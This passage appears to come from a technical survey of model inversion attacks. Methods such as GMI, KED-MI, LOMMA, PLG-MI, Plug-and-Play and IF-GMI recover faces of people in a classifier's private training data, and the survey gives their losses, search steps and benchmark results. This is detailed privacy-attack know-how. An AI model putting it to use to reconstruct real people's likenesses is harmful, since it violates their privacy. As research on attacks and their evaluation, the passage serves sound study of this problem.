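The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between accuracy and variety. When $\gamma = 0$, only the identity loss counts. When $\gamma = 1$, the solution is the one given by Bayes' rule, assuming that the classifier's scores are true probabilities and the public faces are distributed like the private ones. Neither assumption is reliable, so the attacker can adjust $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ increases beyond 1, the solution approaches the distribution of random public faces.

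Wang and colleagues also used a stronger generator, StyleGAN, which can take a separate latent vector at each layer. Early layers mostly determine facial features, and later ones affect lighting and shading. VMI learns a distribution for each layer, which lets it change the face more than the lighting. They tried normal distributions and normalizing flows, which turn normal noise into more complicated distributions through a series of reversible steps.

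The table gives attack accuracy on CelebA in per cent, followed by recall. Recall is the share of a person's real photographs that fall within the range covered by the reconstructions, so it measures how varied the reconstructions are. DCGAN is an older and simpler design than StyleGAN.

| Generator and distribution | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.001$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, flow | 33 / 0.00 | 37 / 0.01 | 13 / 0.13 |
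| StyleGAN, normal | 57 / 0.22 | 56 / 0.25 | 23 / 0.42 |
| StyleGAN, flow | 58 / 0.11 | 55 / 0.15 | 39 / 0.21 |

With DCGAN, the predicted collapse largely happened at $\gamma = 0$. Recall was 0.00 with a flow and 0.03 with a normal distribution, which is the case most like KED-MI. With StyleGAN, much of the variety remained even without the divergence term, perhaps because the search ended before reaching its optimum. KED-MI's search also stops early, and Chen and colleagues show reconstructions of the same person with different poses, expressions and hair.

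Most of the gain in accuracy came from replacing DCGAN with StyleGAN, which raised accuracy from 24% to 57% for normal distributions at $\gamma = 0$. The divergence term mainly increased variety while lowering accuracy. GMI reached only 7% in this test, but Wang and colleagues had to reimplement it because the original code was not public. Their comparison on CelebA doesn't include KED-MI.

VMI is also much slower than KED-MI. Nguyen and colleagues found that VMI took about 365 hours on one graphics processor to attack 100 people, or more than 3.5 hours per person. KED-MI took 0.35 hours for 300 people on a similar processor, or about 4 seconds per person.

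### LOMMA: a different loss and extra classifiers

GMI, KED-MI and VMI search differently but use the same identity loss. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this loss suits training a classifier better than inverting one. If the classifier gives three people logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss for the first is 0.41. Raising the first logit to 4 reduces the loss to 0.07, but so does lowering the other two by 2 each. The second change makes the face look less like the other people but no more like the first.

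They therefore maximise the right person's logit directly:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\, h^{\top} w_k + \lambda \left\|h - h_{\text{reg}}\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the classifier's last layer receives and $w_k$ is the list of weights for person $k$. Their product is the logit. The second term stops the search from raising the logit merely by making every feature larger. It pulls the features towards $h_{\text{reg}}$, which the attacker draws from a normal distribution fitted to the features of 5,000 public photographs.

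The second part of LOMMA addresses what Nguyen and colleagues call overfitting. They took 1,500 faces that KED-MI produced from ResNet-152 and passed them to VGG16, which was trained on the same private photographs. For 26.7% of the faces, the identity loss was low on ResNet-152 but high on VGG16. These faces apparently fitted the peculiarities of ResNet-152 instead of the person's appearance.

KED-MI's test with three classifiers had already shown a remedy, but few attackers will have several networks trained on the same private data. LOMMA makes substitutes by distillation, the technique AdvGAN uses to copy a black-box classifier. The attacker trains three smaller networks of a different design to reproduce the target classifier's outputs on public photographs, and averages the identity losses of all four networks during the search. The new networks learn about the private people only through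 the target classifier, so they can't add information about anyone, but they help because they are unlikely to reproduce all of its quirks.

The table gives attack accuracy in per cent with public faces from CelebA:

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | 74.0 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| KED-MI, logit loss | 89.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| KED-MI, extra networks | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
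| KED-MI, both | 90.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| GMI | 19.1 | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| GMI, both | 77.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |

KED-MI's starting figures benefit from limiting each latent number to between −1 and 1. Without the limit, its accuracy against VGG16 was 67.9%.

For KED-MI, most of the gain comes from the logit loss, which takes no extra time, while the extra networks make the search about 1.7 times as long. Most surprisingly, GMI with both changes did slightly better than ordinary KED-MI, even though it uses a generic GAN and searches for a single point. Chen and colleagues were therefore right that GMI failed to extract some of the information in the classifier, but an attacker can recover much of it without their specialised GAN.

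The improvement persists under distribution shift. With FFHQ as the public data, LOMMA raised KED-MI's accuracy from 41% to 63% against VGG16 and from 53% to 77% against ResNet-152. It also raised VMI's accuracy on CelebA from 60% to 75%.

Other measures are less favourable. When Nguyen and colleagues added LOMMA to KED-MI with CelebA faces, FID rose from 25–31 to 34–39, so the reconstructions as a group resembled the private photographs less. Increasing the weight of the feature penalty from 1 to 10 lowered attack accuracy from 92.5% to 85.8%, yet it also reduced the distance to the nearest training photograph. The penalty pulls features towards those of typical public faces, which may be fairly close to everyone's features even when the reconstruction is not a good likeness of the target.

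An attacker can add LOMMA to any of these attacks. Fang and colleagues list two later additions of this kind. PPDG-MI fine-tunes the generator, and AlignMI averages the loss gradient over slightly altered versions of each reconstruction.

### PLG-MI: a separate set of faces for each person

In KED-MI, the generator learns about the private classes only through the discriminator's features. It also makes faces for all 1,000 people from the same latent space, so a search for employee 17 may end among faces that resemble employee 402. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the generator the identity number as a second input, making it a conditional GAN that produces a face $G(z, k)$ for a chosen person $k$.

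Training such a GAN requires labelled pictures, but the attacker has no pictures of the private people. Instead, for each employee, the attacker selects the 30 public photographs that the target classifier scores highest for that employee and labels them with the employee's number. These pseudo-labels give the generator a rough starting point for each person, because the selected strangers usually share the person's sex, hair colour and skin tone but differ clearly in detail.

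The generator's loss has two parts:

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[D(G(z, k), k)\right] + 0.2\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{margin}}\left(A(G(z, k)), k\right)\right].$$

The first rewards faces that the discriminator accepts as real pictures with the label $k$. The second rewards faces that the target classifier assigns to person $k$. $A$ stands for random changes to the picture, such as cropping, rotating or recolouring, which make it harder for a fragile pattern to get the face classified as person $k$. In the second stage, the attacker fixes $k$ and changes only $z$, taking 600 steps from each of five random starts and using two randomly changed versions of the face at every step.

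PLG-MI uses a margin loss in both stages:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x, k) = \max_{j \neq k} o_j(x) - o_k(x).$$

This is AdvGAN's attack loss without the floor at zero, so the search keeps widening the gap between the right person's logit and the highest other logit even after the classifier predicts that person. Cross-entropy also decreases as this gap widens, but its gradient with respect to the right person's logit shrinks from −0.5 at a score of 0.5 to −0.01 at a score of 0.99. The margin loss's gradient is always −1.

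LOMMA may also succeed because the gradient of a logit loss doesn't vanish either. PLG-MI's margin loss can fall without the target logit rising, the same weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found in cross-entropy. With a target logit of 2 and others of 1 and 0, the margin loss falls from −1 to −3 whether the target logit rises by 2 or the others fall by 2. PLG-MI's high accuracy therefore suggests that keeping the gradient strong may matter more than ignoring the other logits, but neither team tested the two explanations separately.

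Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks on classifiers trained on CelebA, with attack accuracy in per cent:

| Public faces | Target classifier | GMI | KED-MI | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | VGG16 | 21 | 63 | 97 |
| CelebA | face.evoLVe | 29 | 74 | 99 |
| FFHQ | VGG16 | 11 | 34 | 89 |
| FFHQ | face.evoLVe | 13 | 47 | 95 |
| FaceScrub | VGG16 | 2 | 5 | 55 |
| FaceScrub | face.evoLVe | 3 | 9 | 57 |

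Against ResNet-152, PLG-MI reached 100% with CelebA and 68% with FaceScrub. For both KED-MI and PLG-MI, the paper's ResNet-152 results for FFHQ are identical to those for CelebA in every measure, which suggests a copying error.

KED-MI scores lower here than in its own paper, with 63% instead of 72% against VGG16 and 5% instead of 13% when the public faces come from FaceScrub. Differences of ten percentage points between papers may therefore come from details of the set-up. PLG-MI's lead under distribution shift is far larger than that.

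Yuan and colleagues blame KED-MI's weakness on feature matching. Earlier research on GANs had found that this loss helps produce a good discriminator but makes the generator worse, and an inversion attacker needs a good generator. They also argue that one normal distribution can't describe a class whose pictures vary as much as those in CIFAR-10. On that dataset, PLG-MI reached 76% and KED-MI 50%, although Chen and colleagues had reported 96% for KED-MI with a different target classifier. On MNIST, PLG-MI reached 60% and KED-MI 29%, with poor reconstructions of the digit 3.

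Both attacks require a GAN fitted to the target classifier. To test how close the fit must be, Yuan and colleagues trained PLG-MI's GAN on FaceScrub with one classifier and used it against another. The GAN trained with VGG16 reached 81% against ResNet-152, compared with 68% for the GAN trained with ResNet-152 itself. KED-MI reached 12% in the same test. As with LOMMA's extra networks, using two classifiers may have helped to remove faces that rely on one classifier's quirks.

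All the classifiers in that test were trained to recognize the same 1,000 people, so each identity number referred to the same person in all of them. A classifier trained on other people would give the public photographs different pseudo-labels, and the attacker would have to train a new GAN. Fang and colleagues note that GANs trained by the attacker take a lot of computation to train and produce images of only 64 by 64 pixels because the public data is of limited quality.

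## The Plug-and-Play attack: one ready-made GAN for many classifiers

In KED-MI and PLG-MI, the attacker uses the target classifier's scores to train the GAN, so every new classifier needs a new GAN. Training takes more compute as pictures get larger. When Struppek and colleagues trained KED-MI's GAN at 256 by 256 pixels, training went through the FFHQ pictures 280 times, and the resulting GAN could attack only one classifier. Such a GAN also works less well when the public pictures differ in style from the private ones, because the target classifier's scores for the public pictures are less reliable and the GAN is trained on those errors.

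The Plug-and-Play attack, which Struppek's team published in 2022, uses the target classifier only during the search. The GAN can therefore be one that somebody else trained and released, provided that it makes pictures of the right kind, such as faces for a face classifier. An attacker can download it once and use it against any number of classifiers. (GMI allows this too if the attacker leaves out its diversity term, but its GAN is much simpler.)

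### StyleGAN2 and its intermediate space

Struppek and colleagues mainly used StyleGAN2, which researchers at Nvidia had released in versions already trained on several collections of pictures. Its generator has two parts:

$$w = G_{\text{map}}(z), \qquad x = G_{\text{syn}}(w).$$

The mapping network turns a random latent vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, and the synthesis network uses $w$ at each of its layers to produce an image. The attacker searches over $w$ and no longer needs $z$ once the search begins.

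The attack searches over $w$ because features are less entangled in the intermediate space. Changing $z$ to make a face older might also change its hair, whereas a change in $w$ is more likely to affect only one feature. A search step that widens the jaw is therefore less likely to undo an earlier step that corrected the eyebrows.

The version trained on FFHQ turns a $w$ of 512 numbers into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million colour values. VMI searches for a separate vector at each layer, but Struppek and colleagues used the same $w$ for all layers to keep the search small.

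### From 2,000 random faces to 50 reconstructions

Suppose the attacker has the company's classifier and wants to see employee 17's face. StyleGAN2 first generates 2,000 faces from random latent vectors. The attacker crops each face to its central 800 by 800 pixels, shrinks it to the classifier's training size of 224 by 224, and averages the classifier's scores for employee 17 on the face and its mirror image. The 200 faces with the highest averages become the starting points. The attacker can reuse the same 2,000 faces for every employee, because the classifier scores a face for all of them in one pass. For CelebA classifiers, which cover more people, Struppek and colleagues started from 5,000 faces.

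The attacker then adjusts each of the 200 vectors in 50 small steps to minimise

$$L\big(o(T(G_{\text{syn}}(w))),\, c\big),$$

where $T$ is a series of transformations of the picture, $o$ is the classifier's list of logits, $c$ is the attacked person and $L$ is the Poincaré loss. In each step, the attacker crops and shrinks the face as before, cuts out a random patch that covers 90% to 100% of it, and enlarges the patch to full size again. Cropping and resizing are differentiable, so the gradient can pass through them on its way back to $w$.

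The central crop reduces the distribution shift by removing much of what surrounds the face in FFHQ pictures. The attacker must know roughly what the private pictures look like to choose this crop. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker without this knowledge could try several settings and compare the results. The random crop guards against fragile patterns, as PLG-MI's random changes do.

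After the search, the classifier gives nearly all 200 faces a score close to 1, including the bad ones. Struppek and colleagues showed this with three faces they deliberately spoiled by feeding the classifier pictures of the wrong size, using cross-entropy, and taking steps that were too large. None looked like the targeted person, but all scored nearly 1.

The last stage therefore measures how well each score survives further changes to the picture. The attacker takes 100 random patches of each face, averages their scores,

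$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_c\big(T_i(x)\big),$$

and keeps the 50 faces with the highest averages. These patches cover only 50% to 90% of the picture and vary in shape. They need to be harsher than the ones used in the search, because a bad face may have adapted to the milder ones. For the three spoiled faces, the average fell almost to 0.

Struppek and colleagues took this idea from membership inference, where earlier work had found that a classifier's outputs for its training pictures are unusually stable under such changes. They also tried adding random noise to the picture or to $w$, and testing each face with adversarial perturbations. These alternatives took longer and did not improve the selection.

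### Why the attack has no discriminator

GMI and KED-MI include a discriminator in the search to keep the faces realistic. But a discriminator trained on FFHQ measures how much a face resembles an FFHQ picture, so under distribution shift it pulls the search away from the private pictures the attacker is trying to reach. Struppek and colleagues left out the discriminator and relied on StyleGAN2 to keep the pictures realistic.

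A test supports leaving out StyleGAN2's own discriminator. Adding it with a weight of 0.1 cut attack accuracy from 94.0% to 79.4% on a FaceScrub classifier, and lowering the weight improved the results again. FID improved slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6, so the discriminator made the faces as a group a little more like the private photographs, but made them worse likenesses of the people they were meant to show.

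### A gradient that does not vanish

Cross-entropy has the shrinking gradient that PLG-MI's margin loss avoids. The reason lies in the softmax function, for which $\partial p_c / \partial o_c = p_c(1 - p_c)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_c}\left(-\log p_c\right) = -\frac{1}{p_c}\,p_c(1 - p_c) = p_c - 1 .$$

For every other person $k$, the derivative is $p_k$, so all the derivatives approach 0 as $p_c$ approaches 1. Struppek and colleagues observed that visible changes to the face happen mostly while the score is still low. If a random starting face has the wrong nose but quickly reaches a high score for other reasons, little gradient remains to correct the nose.

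They replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. In the Poincaré ball, all points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and distances grow without limit towards the edge. The attacker divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a vector $u$, and measures how far $u$ is from a target $v$:

$$L_{\text{Poincaré}} = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|_2^2}{\left(1 - \|u\|_2^2\right)\left(1 - \|v\|_2^2\right)}\right), \qquad u = \frac{o}{\|o\|_1}.$$

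The target $v$ has 0.9999 for the attacked person and 0 for everyone else. A value of exactly 1 would put $v$ on the edge and make the denominator zero.

For example, if a classifier for three people outputs logits of 8, 1 and 1, dividing them by their sum gives $u = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. The squared distance to $v$ is 0.060, and the two factors in the denominator are 0.34 and 0.0002, so the fraction is about 1,764 and the loss is 8.17. The next table compares the two losses and their gradients with respect to the first logit as that logit rises.

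| Logits | Softmax score | Cross-entropy gradient | Poincaré loss | Poincaré gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.576 | −0.42 | 9.39 | −0.40 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.998 | −0.0018 | 8.17 | −0.12 |
| 18, 1, 1 | above 0.9999999 | −0.00000008 | 7.39 | −0.05 |

The gradients are almost equal at the start. Between the second row and the third, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 and the Poincaré gradient by a factor of about 2. At a score of 0.998, the cross-entropy loss has almost no room left to fall, but the Poincaré loss can still fall from 8.17 to 7.39 or lower.

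The loss depends on each logit's share of the total, so logits of 16, 2 and 2 give the same loss as 8, 1 and 1. The search therefore can't lower the loss just by scaling up all the logits together, whereas LOMMA needs a separate penalty to prevent this. Like cross-entropy, however, the loss can also fall because the non-target logits move closer to zero.

In a test on ten people, gradients quickly began to vanish with cross-entropy, but with the Poincaré loss they remained even when scores were high. When the attack started from one poorly chosen face, cross-entropy kept most of the original features, whereas the Poincaré loss changed them substantially. Larger steps with cross-entropy either changed little or produced unrealistic faces.

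The size of the gradient may not be the whole explanation. These searches used Adam, an optimisation method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient that only shrinks should still produce steps of nearly normal length. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Near the end of the search, the cross-entropy gradient depends mostly on the strongest rivals, because the derivative for each other person is that person's score, while the Poincaré loss pushes all the other logits towards zero. Struppek and colleagues did not separate the effects of size and direction, and results from 2026 suggest that other losses can do better once the step size changes.

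### The 2022 comparison on FaceScrub

Struppek and colleagues compared four attacks on a ResNet-18 they had trained to recognise the 530 people in FaceScrub, with FFHQ as the public data. Attack accuracy and top-5 accuracy are in per cent. FaceNet distance is the distance to the nearest neighbour in FaceNet's feature space.

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FaceNet distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
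| GMI | 13.1 | 33.9 | 1.26 | 77.8 |
| KED-MI | 5.7 | 13.1 | 1.44 | 207.1 |
| VMI | 61.6 | 72.6 | 0.95 | 63.3 |
| Plug-and-Play | 88.5 | 98.2 | 0.74 | 41.7 |

GMI and KED-MI were at a disadvantage because their GANs were designed for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Struppek and colleagues added layers to reach 256 by 256. But VMI used the same StyleGAN2 as Plug-and-Play, so its lower accuracy must come from how it searches.

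Part of Plug-and-Play's lead over VMI comes from selection. Plug-and-Play made 200 faces per person and kept the best 50, while each of the other attacks made 50. On another FaceScrub classifier, skipping this selection lowered Plug-and-Play's score by 13 percentage points, about half of its lead over VMI here. An attacker could apply the same selection to any of the other attacks.

It is surprising that KED-MI did worse than GMI, because it had easily beaten GMI when the public and private faces both came from CelebA. Struppek and colleagues suspect that fitting the GAN to one classifier leads it to produce images that fool the classifier when the public data comes from elsewhere. The FID of 207 is consistent with this, since it means the pictures were very unlike the private photographs.

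The gap between GMI and KED-MI is less certain than it appears in the table. In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024) list KED-MI at 12.7% in the same setting, almost level with GMI's 13.1%. When they added LOMMA's logit loss and extra networks to both attacks, GMI reached 82.8% and KED-MI only 54.9%. The better result with GMI's generic GAN supports the suspicion that KED-MI's GAN suffers under distribution shift. It also means GMI's poor result in 2022 had more to do with its search than with its simple GAN.

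Plug-and-Play is also faster. On a single Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took about 5 minutes to produce 200 faces of one person, while VMI took about 35 minutes per person with normal distributions and 2 hours with flows. At these rates, attacking all 530 people would take about 44 hours with Plug-and-Play and about 309 hours with the faster version of VMI.

To keep the conditions equal in this comparison, Struppek and colleagues trained a smaller StyleGAN2 on cropped FFHQ pictures instead of using a ready-made GAN. This took four graphics processors and 25 million training images. With the full-size, publicly available version, Plug-and-Play did better still, reaching 95.5% against the same kind of classifier.

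### More classifiers, painted portraits and dogs

They then used downloaded versions of StyleGAN2 against classifiers with three other designs. The attack accuracies are in per cent:

| Private data | GAN's training data | ResNeSt-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 94.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 |
| FaceScrub | MetFaces | 75.0 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 83.0 | 80.6 | 73.1 |
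| CelebA | MetFaces | 37.1 | 39.6 | 30.9 |
| Stanford Dogs | AFHQ Dogs | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.7 |

With the same FFHQ generator and settings, attack accuracy was between 89.6% and 95.5% on all 13 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, regardless of their design. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, repeated the attack on a ResNet-152 they had trained on FaceScrub themselves and got 88.2%. Their classifier was somewhat more accurate on test photographs than the original (95.8% compared with 93.7%), so the small difference in attack accuracy can't be due to a weaker target.

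A likely reason CelebA was harder to attack than FaceScrub is that the CelebA classifiers were trained to recognize 1,000 people from about 27 photographs each, while the FaceScrub classifiers were trained on 530 people with about 64 each. The CelebA classifiers were also less accurate, at 85% to 87% on test photographs compared with 93% to 96%. Distribution shift does not explain the difference, because FFHQ is closer by FID to the CelebA photographs (59.5) than to the FaceScrub ones (77.9).

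MetFaces contains 1,336 faces from paintings and other works of art, most of them with light skin. With a generator trained on MetFaces, the attack still recovered features of some people but failed for others. Struppek and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of variety in the portraits. A generator trained on few faces with darker skin may be unable to produce one, even when the classifier's gradient clearly points towards it.

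FaceNet distances suggest that the FFHQ reconstructions come fairly close to the real people. For the three FaceScrub classifiers in the table, the distance from a reconstruction to the closest real photograph of the person averaged between 0.69 and 0.72. Two real FaceScrub photographs of the same person are 0.63 apart on average. Because this second figure averages over all of a person's photographs, not just the closest, comparing the two overstates how close the reconstructions are.

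The resolution of the reconstructions can also mislead. They are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, far larger than the classifier's training pictures, so the extra detail must come from FFHQ. A viewer can't tell which details come from the classifier and which StyleGAN2 added.

The dog test involves no private information, but it shows that the attack works on more than human faces. AFHQ Dogs contains close-ups of dogs' faces, while Stanford Dogs contains whole scenes, some with people or several dogs. But the two share some breeds, so the generator had already learned from pictures of some of the classes under attack. Attack accuracy was higher than the evaluation classifier's 79.8% accuracy on real test photographs, so the reconstructions are apparently clearer examples of their breed than many real photographs.

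In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) extended inversion to models that answer questions about a picture in words. They trained such models to name the people in photographs, then attacked them using the same FFHQ generator and similar selection steps. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B trained on FaceScrub, human judges accepted 56.9% of the reconstructions as the right person, and the evaluation classifier accepted 37.6%.

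### Which parts of the attack matter

To find out what each part contributes, Struppek and colleagues changed one at a time while attacking the ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub:

| Version | Attack accuracy (%) | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 76.0 | 0.89 |
| No central crop | 84.5 | 0.80 |
| Pictures shrunk to 168 pixels | 81.0 | 0.81 |
| No random crop | 92.5 | 0.73 |
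| No initial selection | 90.3 | 0.76 |
| No final selection | 80.5 | 0.82 |
| BigGAN in place of StyleGAN2 | 57.7 | 1.01 |

Of the changes to the search and selection, the loss matters most. Replacing it with cross-entropy raised the share of failures from 6% to 24%, even though Struppek and colleagues used the best of three step sizes they tried for cross-entropy.

The final selection contributes almost as much. Of the 200 faces that the search produces, about 161 already pass as the right person, and the selection mostly discards the others without improving any face. This helps an attacker who has no evaluation classifier and would otherwise have to guess which of the 200 to trust. The random crop during the search may add so little because the final selection can remove many of the faces that the crop would have prevented.

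The picture's size and framing strongly affect the attack's success. Shrinking the faces to 168 pixels, below the size of the classifier's training pictures, reduced it by 13 percentage points, probably because fine detail was lost. Enlarging them to 299 pixels reduced it by about 5 points. An attacker who knows only the weights may have to find a suitable size by trial and error.

The attack also worked, though much less well, with BigGAN, an older design that Struppek and colleagues trained on FFHQ themselves. BigGAN's faces were visibly worse than StyleGAN2's, although the researchers expect that more careful training would narrow the gap. The attacker can plug in any generator, but the results depend on how good it is. If nobody has released a suitable GAN, for example for an unusual type of medical scan, the attacker must still collect pictures and train one.

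### IF-GMI: changing features inside the generator

Plug-and-Play generates the whole image from a single $w$. If no $w$ produces employee 17's eyes and jaw together, the search can only find the closest match. This limit is more restrictive when the generator was trained on portraits. Qiu and colleagues relaxed it with IF-GMI, which also adjusts the values passed between the layers of StyleGAN2's synthesis network.

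This attack divides the synthesis network into blocks that run one after another. It first adjusts $w$ for 50 steps, much as Plug-and-Play does, then runs the first block to get a set of features $f$. For the next 10 steps it adjusts both $f$ and $w$, each time running the remaining blocks to get an image and the target classifier to get the Poincaré loss. It then feeds the adjusted features into the second block and repeats the procedure with that block's output, and then with the third's.

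There are far more of these features than there are numbers in $w$, so the generator can now make pictures that no $w$ would produce. Some of them will not be faces. Qiu and colleagues therefore limit the total change to the features,

$$\|f - f_0\|_1 \le r,$$

where $f_0$ is the block's original output and the left side adds up the absolute changes. The limit $r$ starts at 1,000 and rises for later blocks.

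They compared IF-GMI with earlier attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent:

| Attack | GAN trained on FFHQ | GAN trained on MetFaces |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| KED-MI | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| GMI with LOMMA | 82.8 | 16.0 |
| KED-MI with LOMMA | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| PLG-MI | 75.8 | 43.8 |
| Plug-and-Play | 96.2 | 62.8 |
| IF-GMI | 97.9 | 94.9 |

IF-GMI had little room for improvement with the FFHQ generator, but with the portrait generator it reduced failures from 37% to 5%. FaceNet distance also fell, from 1.04 to 0.84. The search didn't use FaceNet, so the improvement can't have come only from patterns that suit the target classifier. The faces are still further from the real people than those from the FFHQ generator, where the distance was 0.67.

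Against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, the gain was large with both generators. IF-GMI raised attack accuracy from 80.6% to 91.2% with FFHQ and from 39.6% to 78.4% with MetFaces. (A second set of results in the paper gives slightly higher figures for the same tests, 92.2% and 81.7%.)

The limit on the features had little effect on attack accuracy in a test on 100 people from CelebA. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 94.5%, whereas not adjusting the features at all lowered it to 80.3%. The limit may matter little because ten steps per block are too few for the features to drift far.

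The depth at which the attacker intervenes in the network matters more. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues adjusted one block's output at a time. Attack accuracy rose from 71.3% with no adjustment to 83.3% at the fourth block, then levelled off, while FID worsened from 46.2 at the fourth block to 57.0 at the seventh. Later blocks control fine detail, where a search can raise the classifier's score without making the face look more like the person. Adjusting the first three blocks in turn gave the highest accuracy, 84.6%.

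Qiu and colleagues chose the number of blocks by running small trial attacks on ten classes for each combination of public and private data, and comparing their accuracy. A real attacker couldn't do this because they have no evaluation classifier. The advantage on the portraits is too large for this choice to explain, but smaller differences could depend on it.

IF-GMI's faces of each person also vary more. With the FFHQ generator, Plug-and-Play's recall, which measures how much of the range of a person's real photographs the generated faces cover, was 0.003, compared with 0.069 for IF-GMI. Struppek and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an attacker, who wants to know what a person looks like and has little use for seeing them at different ages or in different light.

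### PPDG-MI: moving the generator towards the private faces

IF-GMI improves the results from a generator without changing its weights, whereas Peng, Han and colleagues change the weights in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (2024). They argue that a generator trained on other people will rarely produce a face close to employee 17's, so even a good search is unlikely to find one.

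To test how much this mismatch matters, they mixed private pictures into the data that the image prior learns from. A share $\alpha$ of the pictures came from the public data and the rest from the private data:

$$P'_{\text{prior}} = \alpha P_{\text{prior}} + (1 - \alpha) P_{\text{private}} .$$

With CelebA as the private data and either FFHQ or FaceScrub as the public data, the attack became steadily less successful as the mixture contained less private data. A real attacker can't make such a mixture, because it requires the private pictures that the attack is meant to reveal.

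However, the attacker does have the reconstructions from a first attack, which should look more like the private people than random faces do. PPDG-MI uses them as a substitute. The attacker runs an existing attack, such as Plug-and-Play, and keeps the faces whose scores stay highest under random transformations. The attacker then fine-tunes the generator to make similar faces more often and repeats the process with the new generator.

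Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect with points on a plane instead of pictures. The private data forms three clusters, the public data forms a fourth, and the attack tries to recover the points of one private cluster. Only a small fraction of the recovered points fell in the dense part of that cluster with a fixed generator, compared with all of them after fine-tuning.

For points on a plane, Peng and colleagues had shifted the generator's whole distribution to match the recovered points. Doing the same with faces damaged the generator's ability to make realistic pictures, so for StyleGAN2 they make smaller, local changes. For each selected face, they find a similar one that the generator is already likely to produce, and adjust the generator's weights to bring that face closer to the selected one. For older attacks with small GANs, where the attacker also has the public data, they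 continue ordinary GAN training on the public pictures and the selected reconstructions together.

Peng and colleagues report that PPDG-MI improves on existing attacks with white-box access, black-box access to the scores, and access only to the predicted label. It is less convenient than Plug-and-Play because the attacker has to fine-tune the generator for each new target, although every target can start from the same downloaded generator. Fine-tuning can also reinforce a mistake, because the classifier is the attack's only source of information about employee 17. If the first attack produces a wrong face whose score stays high under the random crops, fine-tuning will make the generator produce more faces like it.

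## Whether reconstructions show the person or only fool the evaluator

Attack accuracy is only as reliable as the evaluation classifier that measures it. Zhang and colleagues used a second network for evaluation because a reconstruction may exploit quirks of the target classifier. But in the face example, both networks were trained on photographs of the same 1,000 employees to tell them apart, so an image that misleads one may also mislead the other.

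Fredrikson's team showed their reconstructions to people in 2015. The papers that introduced GMI, KED-MI and the Plug-and-Play attack report no similar test with people, although Struppek and colleagues called for metrics that include human judgement.

### Images that change while the label stays

An ordinary adversarial example, such as one of AdvGAN's, looks the same as the original but gets a different label. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, defined the opposite kind. Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to an image and $h(x)$ the label that a person would give. An ordinary adversarial example, which they call Type II, satisfies

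$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad h(x') = h(x).$$

A Type I adversarial example satisfies

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad h(x') \neq h(x).$$

The names Type I and Type II come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Tang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that was 98.64% accurate on test digits. They made small changes to a 3 so that the classifier labelled it an 8, although it still looked like a 3. They also used larger changes to turn the 3 into a real 8, which the classifier still labelled a 3.

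Type II examples exploit features that the classifier responds to but people ignore, while Type I examples exploit features that people rely on but the classifier ignores. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 0.8 or on one of radius 1. It has 100 inputs and 90 hidden units, and computes

$$f(x) = w^{\top}(Wx)^2 + b,$$

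where the square applies to each hidden unit separately. $W$ has 90 rows and 100 columns, so there are at least ten independent directions $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Adding such a $v$ to a point leaves the output unchanged. If $v$ has length 0.6 and is at right angles to a point $x$ on the inner sphere, the length of $x + v$ is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$. The new point lies on the outer sphere but keeps the label of the inner one. After training on 64 million points, the network misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random test points, so ordinary testing gave no sign of this weakness.

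Tang and colleagues also made Type I examples by searching the latent space of generators, including StyleGAN. Inversion attacks use much the same search, and their identity loss is low when the classifier assigns the target label, even if the image doesn't show the target person.

When GMI attacked the digit 0, it generated a 6. This is a Type I adversarial example, where $x$ is a real 0 from the private data and $x'$ is the 6. The evaluation classifier detected the error because Chen and colleagues had trained it on all ten digits. If they had trained it only on the private digits 0 to 4, it would have had no label for a 6 and might also have classified it as a 0.

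Evaluation classifiers for faces have outputs only for the people in the private data, so they must assign even a stranger's face to one of those people. Struppek and colleagues point out that a classifier can recognise someone from any combination of features that nobody else in the training data has, and may never learn the person's other features. If only employee 17 had red hair and round glasses, the target and evaluation classifiers might both identify any face with those features as employee 17.

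### Testing whether mistakes transfer

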